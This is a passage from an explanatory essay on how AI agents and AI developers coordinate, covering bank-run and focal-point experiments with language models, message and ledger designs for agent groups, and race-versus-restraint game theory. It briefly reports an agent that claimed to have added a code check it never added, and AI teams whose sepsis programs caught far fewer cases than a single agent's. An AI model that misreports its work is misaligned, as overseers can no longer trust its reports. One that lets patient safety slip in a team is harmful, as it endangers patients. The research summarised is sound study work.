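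When the 30 Q-learners could see θ exactly, they consistently settled on the same rule of redeeming when θ was below about 0.558 and staying otherwise. At that value, an investor would be indifferent between the two if each of the others decided by tossing a coin, so this is a many-player version of the risk-dominant outcome. The global-game threshold is slightly higher because it is calculated by treating every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 as equally likely, and very high numbers disproportionately harm those who stay. The Q-learners coordinated without reasoning about each other, but they did not coordinate on the best outcome when θ was between 0.5 and 0.558.

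The Q-learners did much worse in a version with default risk, where the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This leaves the average return unchanged, and the R1 investors, which calculated averages, behaved as before. The Q-learners redeemed up to a θ of about 0.85, even though staying is best above 0.77 whatever the other investors do.

Suppose a Q-learner has found that staying is worth 1.6 on average at θ = 0.8. Each default lowers its estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The Q-learner then redeems except in its increasingly rare experiments, so it has little chance to correct the mistake.

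In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had already found that Q-learners depart from the theory in a game about attacking a currency. Their thresholds rose as private signals became more accurate, as the theory predicts, whereas the thresholds of the students in New York fell. But the Q-learners attacked too rarely when signals were inaccurate and sometimes too often when signals were accurate. They could also learn to attack together without any information about conditions, or coordinate on a signal that was pure noise. A public signal made them attack less on average but made their thresholds harder to predict.

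### Bank runs with newer models

R1 is an older model, but newer ones also have trouble in games like this. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models in September 2026 in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. In their bank-run game, 15 depositors, all copies of one model, decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They can't communicate, and they see only the bank's totals from the previous round. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit deposited, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives.

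In a second game, eight lenders decide whether to renew a loan or demand repayment. The last column of the table covers a version of the bank game in which depositors could form a coalition. The system held members to their commitment, but they could leave after giving notice.

| Model | Banks that survived, of 5 | Loans repaid, of 5 | Banks that survived with coalitions, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
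| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Under the game's accounting rules, the bank could lose about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits and still survive. But a depositor who was still there when it failed would get at most about 0.84 per unit. If depositors chose only once, this implies that they would need a confidence of at least 0.59 to stay. Because that threshold is above one half, small doubts can spread.

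The design probably made failure more likely, because each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing and the system then drew the action at random. A depositor that reports 7% in every round has a 58% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds, and if all 15 did this, the bank would on average lose slightly more than it could bear. The depositors didn't know how many rounds there would be. Some of the failures may therefore reflect repeated small hedges rather than a belief that a run was coming.

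Coalitions raised the number of surviving banks from 8 to 26 out of 35, though they hardly helped with the two GPT models. The coalitions kept their members' money in the bank and also seem to have reassured other depositors. Depositors that hadn't joined reported withdrawal probabilities of around 20%, while without coalitions the figure rose towards 53%.

### Focal points

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models find focal points. They gave 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In one version, any valid answer would do. In the others, the prompt offered a reward for matching another model's answer, or for giving a different one. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times per version, and also tested 301 people. The table shows how often two answers matched.

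| | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and three smaller DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, o4-mini, two versions of Phi-4 and two sizes of Qwen3.

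Most of the copies' success came from habits they already shared, since they agreed 58% of the time without trying to match. But they also responded to the reward. The models said "1" about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match.

Some models matched less often when they tried to. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same answer 89% of the time when they had no reason to match, and 79% of the time when they were trying to. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the standard version of Phi-4 also matched slightly less often when trying. An agent that thinks hard about what its partner will say can end up rejecting the answer that both would have given automatically.

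The blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a smaller test with models from five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered 75 short prompts and scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. The average score was about 1.7 out of 4 per prompt, so any two models agreed on about 43% of prompts on average. All five chose 7 as a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Given the prompt "An AI model", Grok 4 answered "Grok".

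One commenter argued that this was shared bias rather than coordination. The author replied that the models were reasoning about each other, and quoted Claude looking for a "Schelling point" (another name for a focal point), a term the prompt hadn't used. The test couldn't settle the matter because it always rewarded matching. The figures from Ballestero and colleagues suggest that both were partly right. Different models agreed 36% of the time without a reward for matching and 52% of the time with one.

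Models coordinate less well when the obvious answer depends on culture. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison covers three versions of Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 and 2.5 72B, and GPT-oss 20B and 120B. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

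More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose something arbitrary, such as the first option on the list, which wasn't the same in every run because the order varied. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans improved their performance much more, to human level or above. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.

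### When agents need to do different things

Habits that help copies of an AI agent match each other can make them do worse when a task requires them to act differently. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Many joint tasks partly require agents to act differently because they have to divide the work.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each player submits a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players get the same feedback, such as "too high by 12". They know the group's error but have no plan for who should correct it. If three players each lower their number by 12, the total will be 24 too low.

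The table shows the average number of rounds needed with this kind of feedback, when the models wrote out their reasoning. The game stopped after 15 rounds. The human results come from an earlier experiment.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
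| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Groups of people corrected about 77% of the error on average, while the models corrected about 139%. If they started 20 too high, people would typically end up about 5 too high and the models about 8 too low. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, so the others had fewer changes to adjust to. No model did this. People also got faster from one game to the next, but the models generally didn't.

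When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", small groups of every model that wrote out its reasoning needed fewer rounds than people did. The DeepSeek models took about 6.7 rounds, compared with 9.3 for people. But people gained much more from knowing the size of the error, perhaps because they were better at dividing the correction among themselves.

GPT-4 had trouble taking turns in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. In one game, two players earn something only if they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 10 and the second player 7, and the other does the reverse. People often alternate between the two. When GPT-4 played a program that alternated, it kept choosing the option that paid it more, so they matched only half the time. It could predict the program's moves but didn't use its predictions. It coordinated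 better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The study also tested Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Larger models may be easier to work with. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with choices recorded from students in a game where two players divide disks of different values. Both players lost points for any disk they disagreed on. The human side averaged 18.8 points with the 20B model and 32.0 with the 120B model. The model's own average was 28.5 in both cases.

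### Predicting how many others will join

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 50 GPT-5 agents a problem that the agents could in principle solve by reasoning alone. Each agent had to decide whether to pay a price to join something that became more valuable as more agents joined. Agents also valued joining for its own sake, by different amounts.

The paper illustrates this with six scholars, numbered 1 to 6 by how much they value a conference. Attending costs 4.4, and each other person who attends adds 0.5 to the conference's value. Scholars 5 and 6 would go even alone. Scholar 4 can count on them, which makes the conference worth 5 to her, so she goes too. Scholar 3 can then count on three others, and also goes. Scholar 1 would stay away even if everyone else went. Without her, the conference is worth at most 4 to scholar 2, who also stays away. So four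 people attend.

The game with 50 agents likewise has only one self-sustaining level of attendance, so the agents don't need a shared plan. Even so, the GPT-5 agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, and their predictions differed. They seem to have guessed towards the middle instead of following the reasoning to its end.

When prices had risen or fallen steadily, seeing the results of earlier rounds helped, and a longer history brought the predictions closer together. The history helped little when prices had moved back and forth.

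### Whether copies of one model can count on reasoning alike

An agent that knows its partner is a copy of itself with the same prompt still can't safely assume that the copy will make the same decision, as the R1 investors show. Each copy's decision is one sample from the range of decisions the model might reach. If copies stay 60% of the time, a copy that has just decided to stay should still expect only about 60% of the others to stay.

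When Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was an identical copy, the models' answers changed little. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2 points in the differing task. The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers did.

It's also unclear what an agent should conclude from its similarity to another agent. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs. At 60% similarity, one line of reasoning was that cooperating made the other agent more likely to cooperate. Another was that both agents would defect because both would see that defecting was the better move.

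Even copies that reliably act alike may settle on a bad outcome. Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra caused the bank to collapse every time, while copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash always kept it open. But the DeepSeek copies failed every time in the loan game, so a model's success in one game is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

Copies can therefore count on each other more than strangers can, but how much more depends on the model, the task and the wording. An operator could measure this by running the model many times on the actual prompt and checking how often it acts. If it acts in 70% of runs, two copies fall short of the 0.75 confidence required in the high-risk version of the Act/Wait game.

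### Messages, nested beliefs and newer models

There seem to be no published experiments that test language models on the electronic mail game, or on a comparison between a public announcement and private messages like the one in the butcher and baker study. The nearest is perhaps *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), in which agents play a version of the stag hunt. They speak in turn on a public transcript, and some of their reports are corrupted. This tests whether agents can trust what they read, but not whether the risk of a lost message affects what they do. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, propose using a task with keys and doors to study how approximate common knowledge forms among language models.

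A case study in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) suggests that messages can help agents return to cooperation after they defect. Two agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without messages, each copying the other's previous move. They fell out of step, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, then returned to cooperation together in round 18. The case study covers only one game of each kind.

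Many of these results may not carry over to later models. GPT-4's failure to take turns is the oldest result, and a simple change of prompt reduced it. The number-matching study used older models, and DeepSeek-V3 did better when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5's errors in predicting attendance may shrink as models get better at following long chains of reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies between companies' models and between generations, so later models won't necessarily be more cooperative.

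The split among the R1 investors is harder to attribute to an old model's weakness, because even an agent that reasons better can't deduce which of two self-sustaining outcomes the others will choose. Later models could still avoid the split if they all tended to predict the better outcome.

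## Communication designs for groups of AI agents

Copies of one model may choose differently when their instructions don't favour one outcome, so agents that must act together usually need a way to tell each other the plan. Suppose twenty agents now maintain the service, and it works only if they all switch to the new record format at midnight. A communication design helps if it creates an event that is p-evident for a high p, meaning that whenever the event happens, every agent gives it a probability of at least p. Here the event is "the new version works and all twenty agents have the instruction". If every agent that has the instruction follows it, the agents can act together whenever p is at least the required confidence q.

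### A single broadcast

One agent tests the new version, finds that it works, and sends "switch at midnight" to the other 19. Each message arrives with probability 0.99, independently. The sender's confidence that all 19 arrived is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. A receiver knows that its own message arrived, so it is slightly more confident. The event that all 19 messages arrive is therefore 0.83-evident. That is enough for the high-risk version of the game, where q is 0.75, but not if q is 0.9. With links this reliable, a single broadcast can serve up to 29 agents at q = 0.75 but only 11 at q = 0.9.

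Acknowledgements would make coordination harder, as they do in the electronic mail game. If the sender switched only after hearing back from all 19 receivers, each receiver would have to count on 18 other messages and 19 acknowledgements arriving. The chance that all 37 arrive is 0.69.

### Repeated sending and correlated failures

The sender can instead send the same message three times without asking for replies. An agent then misses all three copies with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and the sender's confidence rises to 0.99998. With two copies, the sender's confidence is 0.998.

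This calculation assumes that each copy has an independent chance of getting through, which is often false. If the sender has the wrong address for an agent, or the agent has crashed, every copy fails. The table shows the sender's confidence when some of the 1% of losses have causes like these.

| Share of losses that affect every copy to an agent | Confidence after one send | Confidence after three sends |
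|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99998 |
| One tenth | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the last row, repeating the message does not help, but a sender that assumed independence would still consider success almost certain. At q = 0.9, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, it would switch and lose 0.74 on average. Sending the copies by different routes is better than sending more copies by the same route.

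Suppose instead that failures hit all the agents at once, because the network is down 1% of the time and otherwise loses nothing. One broadcast then gives the sender a confidence of 0.99 that every agent got the message, rather than 0.83, because only one thing can go wrong instead of 19. An agent that gets the message knows that the network is up, and so is certain that the others got it too. But further copies sent during the same outage don't help, so the sender's confidence stays at 0.99.

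### From delivery to action

An agent that receives an instruction still has to read it, understand it and be willing to carry it out. If delivery and these three steps each succeed 99% of the time for each agent, the sender can be only 47% confident that all 19 other agents will act. To reach 75%, the chance that all four steps succeed must be at least 98.5% for each agent.

Language models have often fallen well short of that. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The software put each message straight into the recipient's next prompt, so delivery was assured. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features.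 Removing their ability to send messages did not significantly change that rate.

The messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. But in one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines and still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand to find the causes.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
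| An agent clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening | 42% |
| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents failed to share information or answer questions | 26% |

A more reliable channel would fix none of these problems. In one case of a broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and then reported that it had done so, but the check was missing. Its partner couldn't see the code before the two sets of changes were merged, and had based its own work on the claim.

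Repetition also uses up steps, which the calculation leaves out. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, many of which repeated earlier status reports. Pairs whose first message included a plan had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs, and the difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty. Longer conversations may also add little. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models with private information often gained nothing from extra turns.

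Some of these losses look avoidable. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studies pairs of agents on problems that either could solve alone with all the information. It concludes that the pairs do worse because of faults in their conversation, not weak reasoning, and that a simple fix can reduce these faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents hand over work as labelled fields, such as a policy number and an incident date, instead of a paragraph. For the switch, the fields could be the version, the time with its time zone, and what to do if a fault appears. Software can reject a message with an empty field before any model guesses the missing information.

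Agents may also misread a message in the same way. If twenty copies of one model all take "midnight" to mean midnight in London, they still switch together, even if the sender meant another time zone. That is harmless here, but if they all misread a fault report in the same way, they would all switch to a broken version.

### Shared logs and deadlines

The sender could write a single entry in a log that every agent reads just before midnight. The p-evident event is then "the entry is there and everyone has read it". If each agent manages to read the log with probability 0.99, p is again 0.83. But an agent that can't open the log knows that it has failed and can try again, whereas an agent that never received a message usually doesn't know that it missed one. A log can therefore bring p much closer to 1 without extra work by the sender.

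A shared record fails when agents read it too early or see an old copy, and a mistaken entry misleads all of them at once. Recording who has read an entry is risky. If agents wait for confirmation that the others have read it, they may also want confirmation that the others have seen that confirmation, which brings back the problem of endless acknowledgements.

Agents don't always need to share everything with everyone. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four agents act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, ordering stock from one another with delays. Sharing information reduced the swings in their orders, and sharing between two neighbours brought benefits comparable to sharing among all four. But each firm was minimizing its own costs and could partly succeed. Information that reaches only some agents is much less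 useful when the whole group fails if one agent doesn't take part.

A deadline can create common knowledge even when messages arrive at uncertain times. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) gives the example of a contract that comes into force at noon if the attorneys have all the signatures by 11:30. If everyone knows that the attorneys' messages take at most five minutes, and everyone can see the same clock, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force. This is Halpern and Moses's timestamped common knowledge in the case where all clocks agree exactly.

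The twenty agents could use the same arrangement, with a cut-off at 11:30 p.m. and the switch at midnight. If delivery is certain, p is 1. If each message has a 0.01 probability of being lost, p is still 0.83, because a clock removes doubt about when a message arrives but not about whether it arrives. Language-model agents may also miss midnight if they are in the middle of a long task, because they normally act only when the surrounding software calls them. An ordinary scheduling program could make the switch more punctually.

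### Coordinators and responsibility

A coordinator can collect information before sending the instruction. Suppose each agent can test only its own part of the service. All twenty agents report to the coordinator, which sends "go" only if it has received "ready" from all of them. An agent that gets "go" knows that every part works and is unsure only whether the other 19 agents got the message too, so p is again 0.83. Sending copies by separate routes can raise p.

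The reports make joint action less common. If each message is sent once and is 99% reliable, all twenty agents switch 67% of the time when every part works. In another 18% of cases a report goes missing and all the agents wait, which is safe. In the remaining 15%, only some of them switch. A coordinator is also a single point of failure, because if it miscounts the reports it can send every agent to a broken version.

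In many teams, the coordinator is a language model that divides up the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In its main experiment, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

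With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for two less capable models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest of the five, at 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation.

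Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of closing these gaps. A group chat, reviews of each other's work, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety were all unreliable. For example, the group chat closed nearly all of the sepsis gap with Mythos Preview but none of it with Opus 4.6. It worked best for the manager to both publish a safety specification before dividing up the work and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either change alone helped inconsistently, and the two together closed only part of the gap on the news task with Opus 4.6.

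Shared belief is one possible explanation, since a specification that all the coders receive resembles a public signal. Another is that someone was now responsible for checking the whole system. To find out, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model search the transcripts for agents that tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each improvement these behaviours could account for.

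| Change to the sepsis team | Average gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain that testing, noticing and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 32 | 62% |
| One agent in place of the team | 24 | 84% |

Clearer responsibility explains the lead's effect better than shared belief does. The specification hardly changed how often anyone tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work. If the problem had been a lack of shared belief, the group chat should have done at least as well as the lead.

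The task also wasn't much like the Act/Wait game. A single coder could have repaired the program, so nobody needed to be confident that eight others would act. It was closer to the bystander experiments, in which people who knew that everyone had seen the problem were less likely to help. The study didn't compare a specification sent to each coder privately with one that all of them knew the others had, which would have tested shared belief directly.

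The evidence for responsibility has limits too. Srinivasan and colleagues could randomly assign a safety lead but not the testing and fixing that followed, so the percentages don't prove cause and effect. Testing and fixing also explained little of the improvement on the news task. All five models were versions of Claude.

The twenty agents may need both remedies. Someone must be assigned to find out whether the new version works, and each agent must be confident that the others will switch.

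### Agreement by discussion

Agents without a coordinator could try to settle the plan among themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested the simplest case, in which 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a number from 0 to 50. The agents had no preference for any number, and every message arrived. They had up to 50 rounds, but stopped earlier if two thirds of them voted to stop.

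Only 42% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all the agents settled on a number that one of them had started with. The rate fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with 16. Both models were small, and the larger one, Qwen3-14B, reached valid agreement in 67% of runs, compared with 16% for Qwen3-8B. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some agents might be malicious lowered their rate from 75% to 59%, although none were.

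Most failed groups ran out of time rather than stopping with different numbers. A successful vote to stop was thus fairly good evidence that everyone agreed, but groups often didn't reach one.

Computer scientists have long had fixed rules that guarantee agreement. If all messages arrive and B agents are malicious, such a rule exists for a group of N agents exactly when N is at least 3B + 1. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that groups running on a small Llama model often failed to agree even when they met this condition. Agreement rose to nearly 100% with a filter that removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. A stricter filter than necessary also worked, and raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten runs with no malicious agents.

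The malicious agents always proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, so a subtler attacker could do more damage. Even so, the result suggests that operators should use a fixed rule to reach agreement where they can, and use the models to decide what to propose.

Discussion can also produce agreement too easily. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed discussions among open-weight models. Agents had agreed prematurely in 71% of failed discussions, compared with 20% of successful ones. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions. Teams of identical models had fewer communication problems but more trouble correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had the same blind spots.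 The agents in such a team could have common p-belief in a plan, with p close to 1, and all switch to a version that doesn't work.

### Ledgers

A blockchain, such as the one behind Bitcoin, lets participants share a log without a host that everyone trusts. Each participant keeps its own copy of the ledger, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent even if some participants cheat. The newest entries in a copy may still change, so participants treat an entry as settled only after a certain number of later entries follow it.

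Halpern and Pass analyze what an honest participant, meaning one that has followed the protocol since joining, knows when it sees a settled entry. Consistency guarantees that the entry will stay in place and that no honest copy will contradict it. Coordination also requires a growth property, because another participant's copy might otherwise stop growing before the entry counts as settled there. Under this property, whenever one honest copy reaches some length, all other honest copies reach it within a time Δ.

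With both properties, every honest participant, including any who join later, will see the entry as settled within Δ. From then on, each will know that all the others will see it as settled within a further Δ, and so on without end. This is a form of the ε-common knowledge that Halpern and Moses defined, adapted to a changing membership.

No known blockchain guarantees both properties. Bitcoin's protocol has them with high probability if most participants are honest and adding an entry is hard enough relative to network delays. A settled entry is therefore p-evident, with p near 1, within a window of time rather than at one moment. That p is an estimate made in advance, but a participant that notices signs of an attack may be much less confident.

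Halpern and Pass show how two parties could use a ledger to sign a contract when an event appears on it. Both must sign within 2Δ of the event, and a party that signs alone suffers an infinite loss. If the ledger protocol guarantees both properties, it is an equilibrium for each party to sign as soon as the event is settled in their own copy of the ledger. If the protocol provides the properties only with high probability, the loss must be finite for this to be an equilibrium.

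The twenty agents could use a ledger in this way if the service can tolerate a mismatch lasting Δ. If it can't, they can combine the ledger with a clock. For example, if Δ is less than an hour, they can switch at midnight if the entry has settled in some honest copy by 11 p.m. The ledger doesn't check whether the new version works, and each agent still has to read the entry.

### Programs that read each other

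Agents can share all the facts and still not know how the others will act on them. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, consider two agents who start with the numbers 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. They exchange numbers over a perfect channel, so the numbers are common knowledge. One agent then picks the smaller number without announcing it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that its choice is common knowledge if and only if its strategy is.

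They define agreement strictly, as common knowledge of the choice, but many joint tasks don't require common knowledge. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own. Suppose Ann sees that Bea holds a 1, which Bea can play now, and that Cy holds a 2, which he can play after the 1. Ann uses her one hint to tell Cy about his 2. If Bea knows Ann's strategy, she infers that she must have the 1 and plays it. Ann can safely give this hint if she knows that Bea knows her strategy, and neither player needs to know anything further about what the other knows.

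An agent can reveal its strategy completely by sharing the program that carries it out. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example of a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection. In the Act/Wait game, a similar program would act if the other program is a copy of it and wait otherwise. It then becomes p-evident that both programs will act, where p is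 the probability that the program each player read is the one that will run.

The comparison is fragile, since one extra space in either program's code makes it fail. Later researchers proposed a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though the process seems circular because each needs proof that the other will cooperate. Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

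Letting programs inspect each other doesn't determine which plan they follow, because two programs that always wait are still an equilibrium in the Act/Wait game. More generally, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), program equilibria can support any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

Language models fit this theory poorly because two agents with identical weights and prompts can still act differently, as the R1 investors did. A check for identical code would approve a pair that then fails to match. It seems more practical for the models to write short, ordinary programs that act for them. The models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) do this, and the best of them scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. That accuracy might be enough with one partner, but an agent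 that read each of 19 programs correctly with a probability of 0.85, independently, would get all of them right only 5% of the time. Twenty agents would do better to submit the same program and have a simple tool compare the copies character by character.

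## When restraint by AI developers is a coordination problem

Two programs can sometimes read each other's code, but rival companies and governments usually have to guess what the others will do. Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to hold back its next model until safety research catches up. More shared belief that others will hold back helps only if the developer is in a coordination game, where it would hold back if it were confident enough that its rivals would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it were certain that they would hold back.

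### One race, two payoff tables

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the choice for two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Let a company's payoff be a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

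pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose that defecting is better when the other defects, so d is greater than b. If a is greater than c, the required confidence is

q = (d − b)/((a − c) + (d − b)).

This is the Act/Wait formula with A = a − c and B = d − b. If c is greater than a, no value of p is high enough.

Askell and her co-authors list five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which raises p. The other four lower q: a larger shared gain from cooperating (a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (b), a smaller advantage from defecting alone (c) and a worse outcome when everyone defects (d).

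*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two firms to show that the size of the danger can determine which game the companies are in. Each firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms that either stop now or never stop. It assumes that a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 a year, that its rival's lowers its profit at 0.2, and that firms discount the future at 0.2. Payoffs are in multiples of current yearly profit.

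| This firm | Its rival | Payoff if the disaster rate is 0.6 a year | Payoff if the disaster rate is 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Stops | Races | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Races | Stops | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Races | Races | 1.4 | 3.3 |

At the higher rate, which means a 45% chance of disaster in the first year, a firm does best to stop if its rival stops. To justify stopping, it needs a confidence of only 0.125 that the rival will stop. At the lower rate, a firm does better to race whatever its rival does, although both firms would be better off if both stopped.

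The boundary is at 0.3, the rate at which racing increases a firm's profit. The confidence firms need is high just above the boundary and falls from 0.69 at a disaster rate of 0.32 to 0.31 at a rate of 0.4.

These are very high levels of danger, but the model assumes that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. If a firm thought a disaster was ten times as bad as losing all its future profits, the boundary would fall to 0.03. The prisoner's dilemma reading is therefore most plausible for developers that think the danger is small or care little about harm to others.

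### The same dispute about states

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In such a dilemma, states can prefer joint restraint out of self-interest.

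Whether restraint is a coordination problem depends largely on how valuable it is to win alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a country that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and winning is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, then racing alone is worth 0.85. Even if the country were certain that its rival would pause, it would pause too only if it valued a joint pause at more than 0.85. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world might well value a joint pause at less than that.

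### What developers say they would do

Most public statements by developers fit both readings. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But stopping alone is a mistake in both columns of the table, so their view doesn't show that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

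Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes a more informative exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did.

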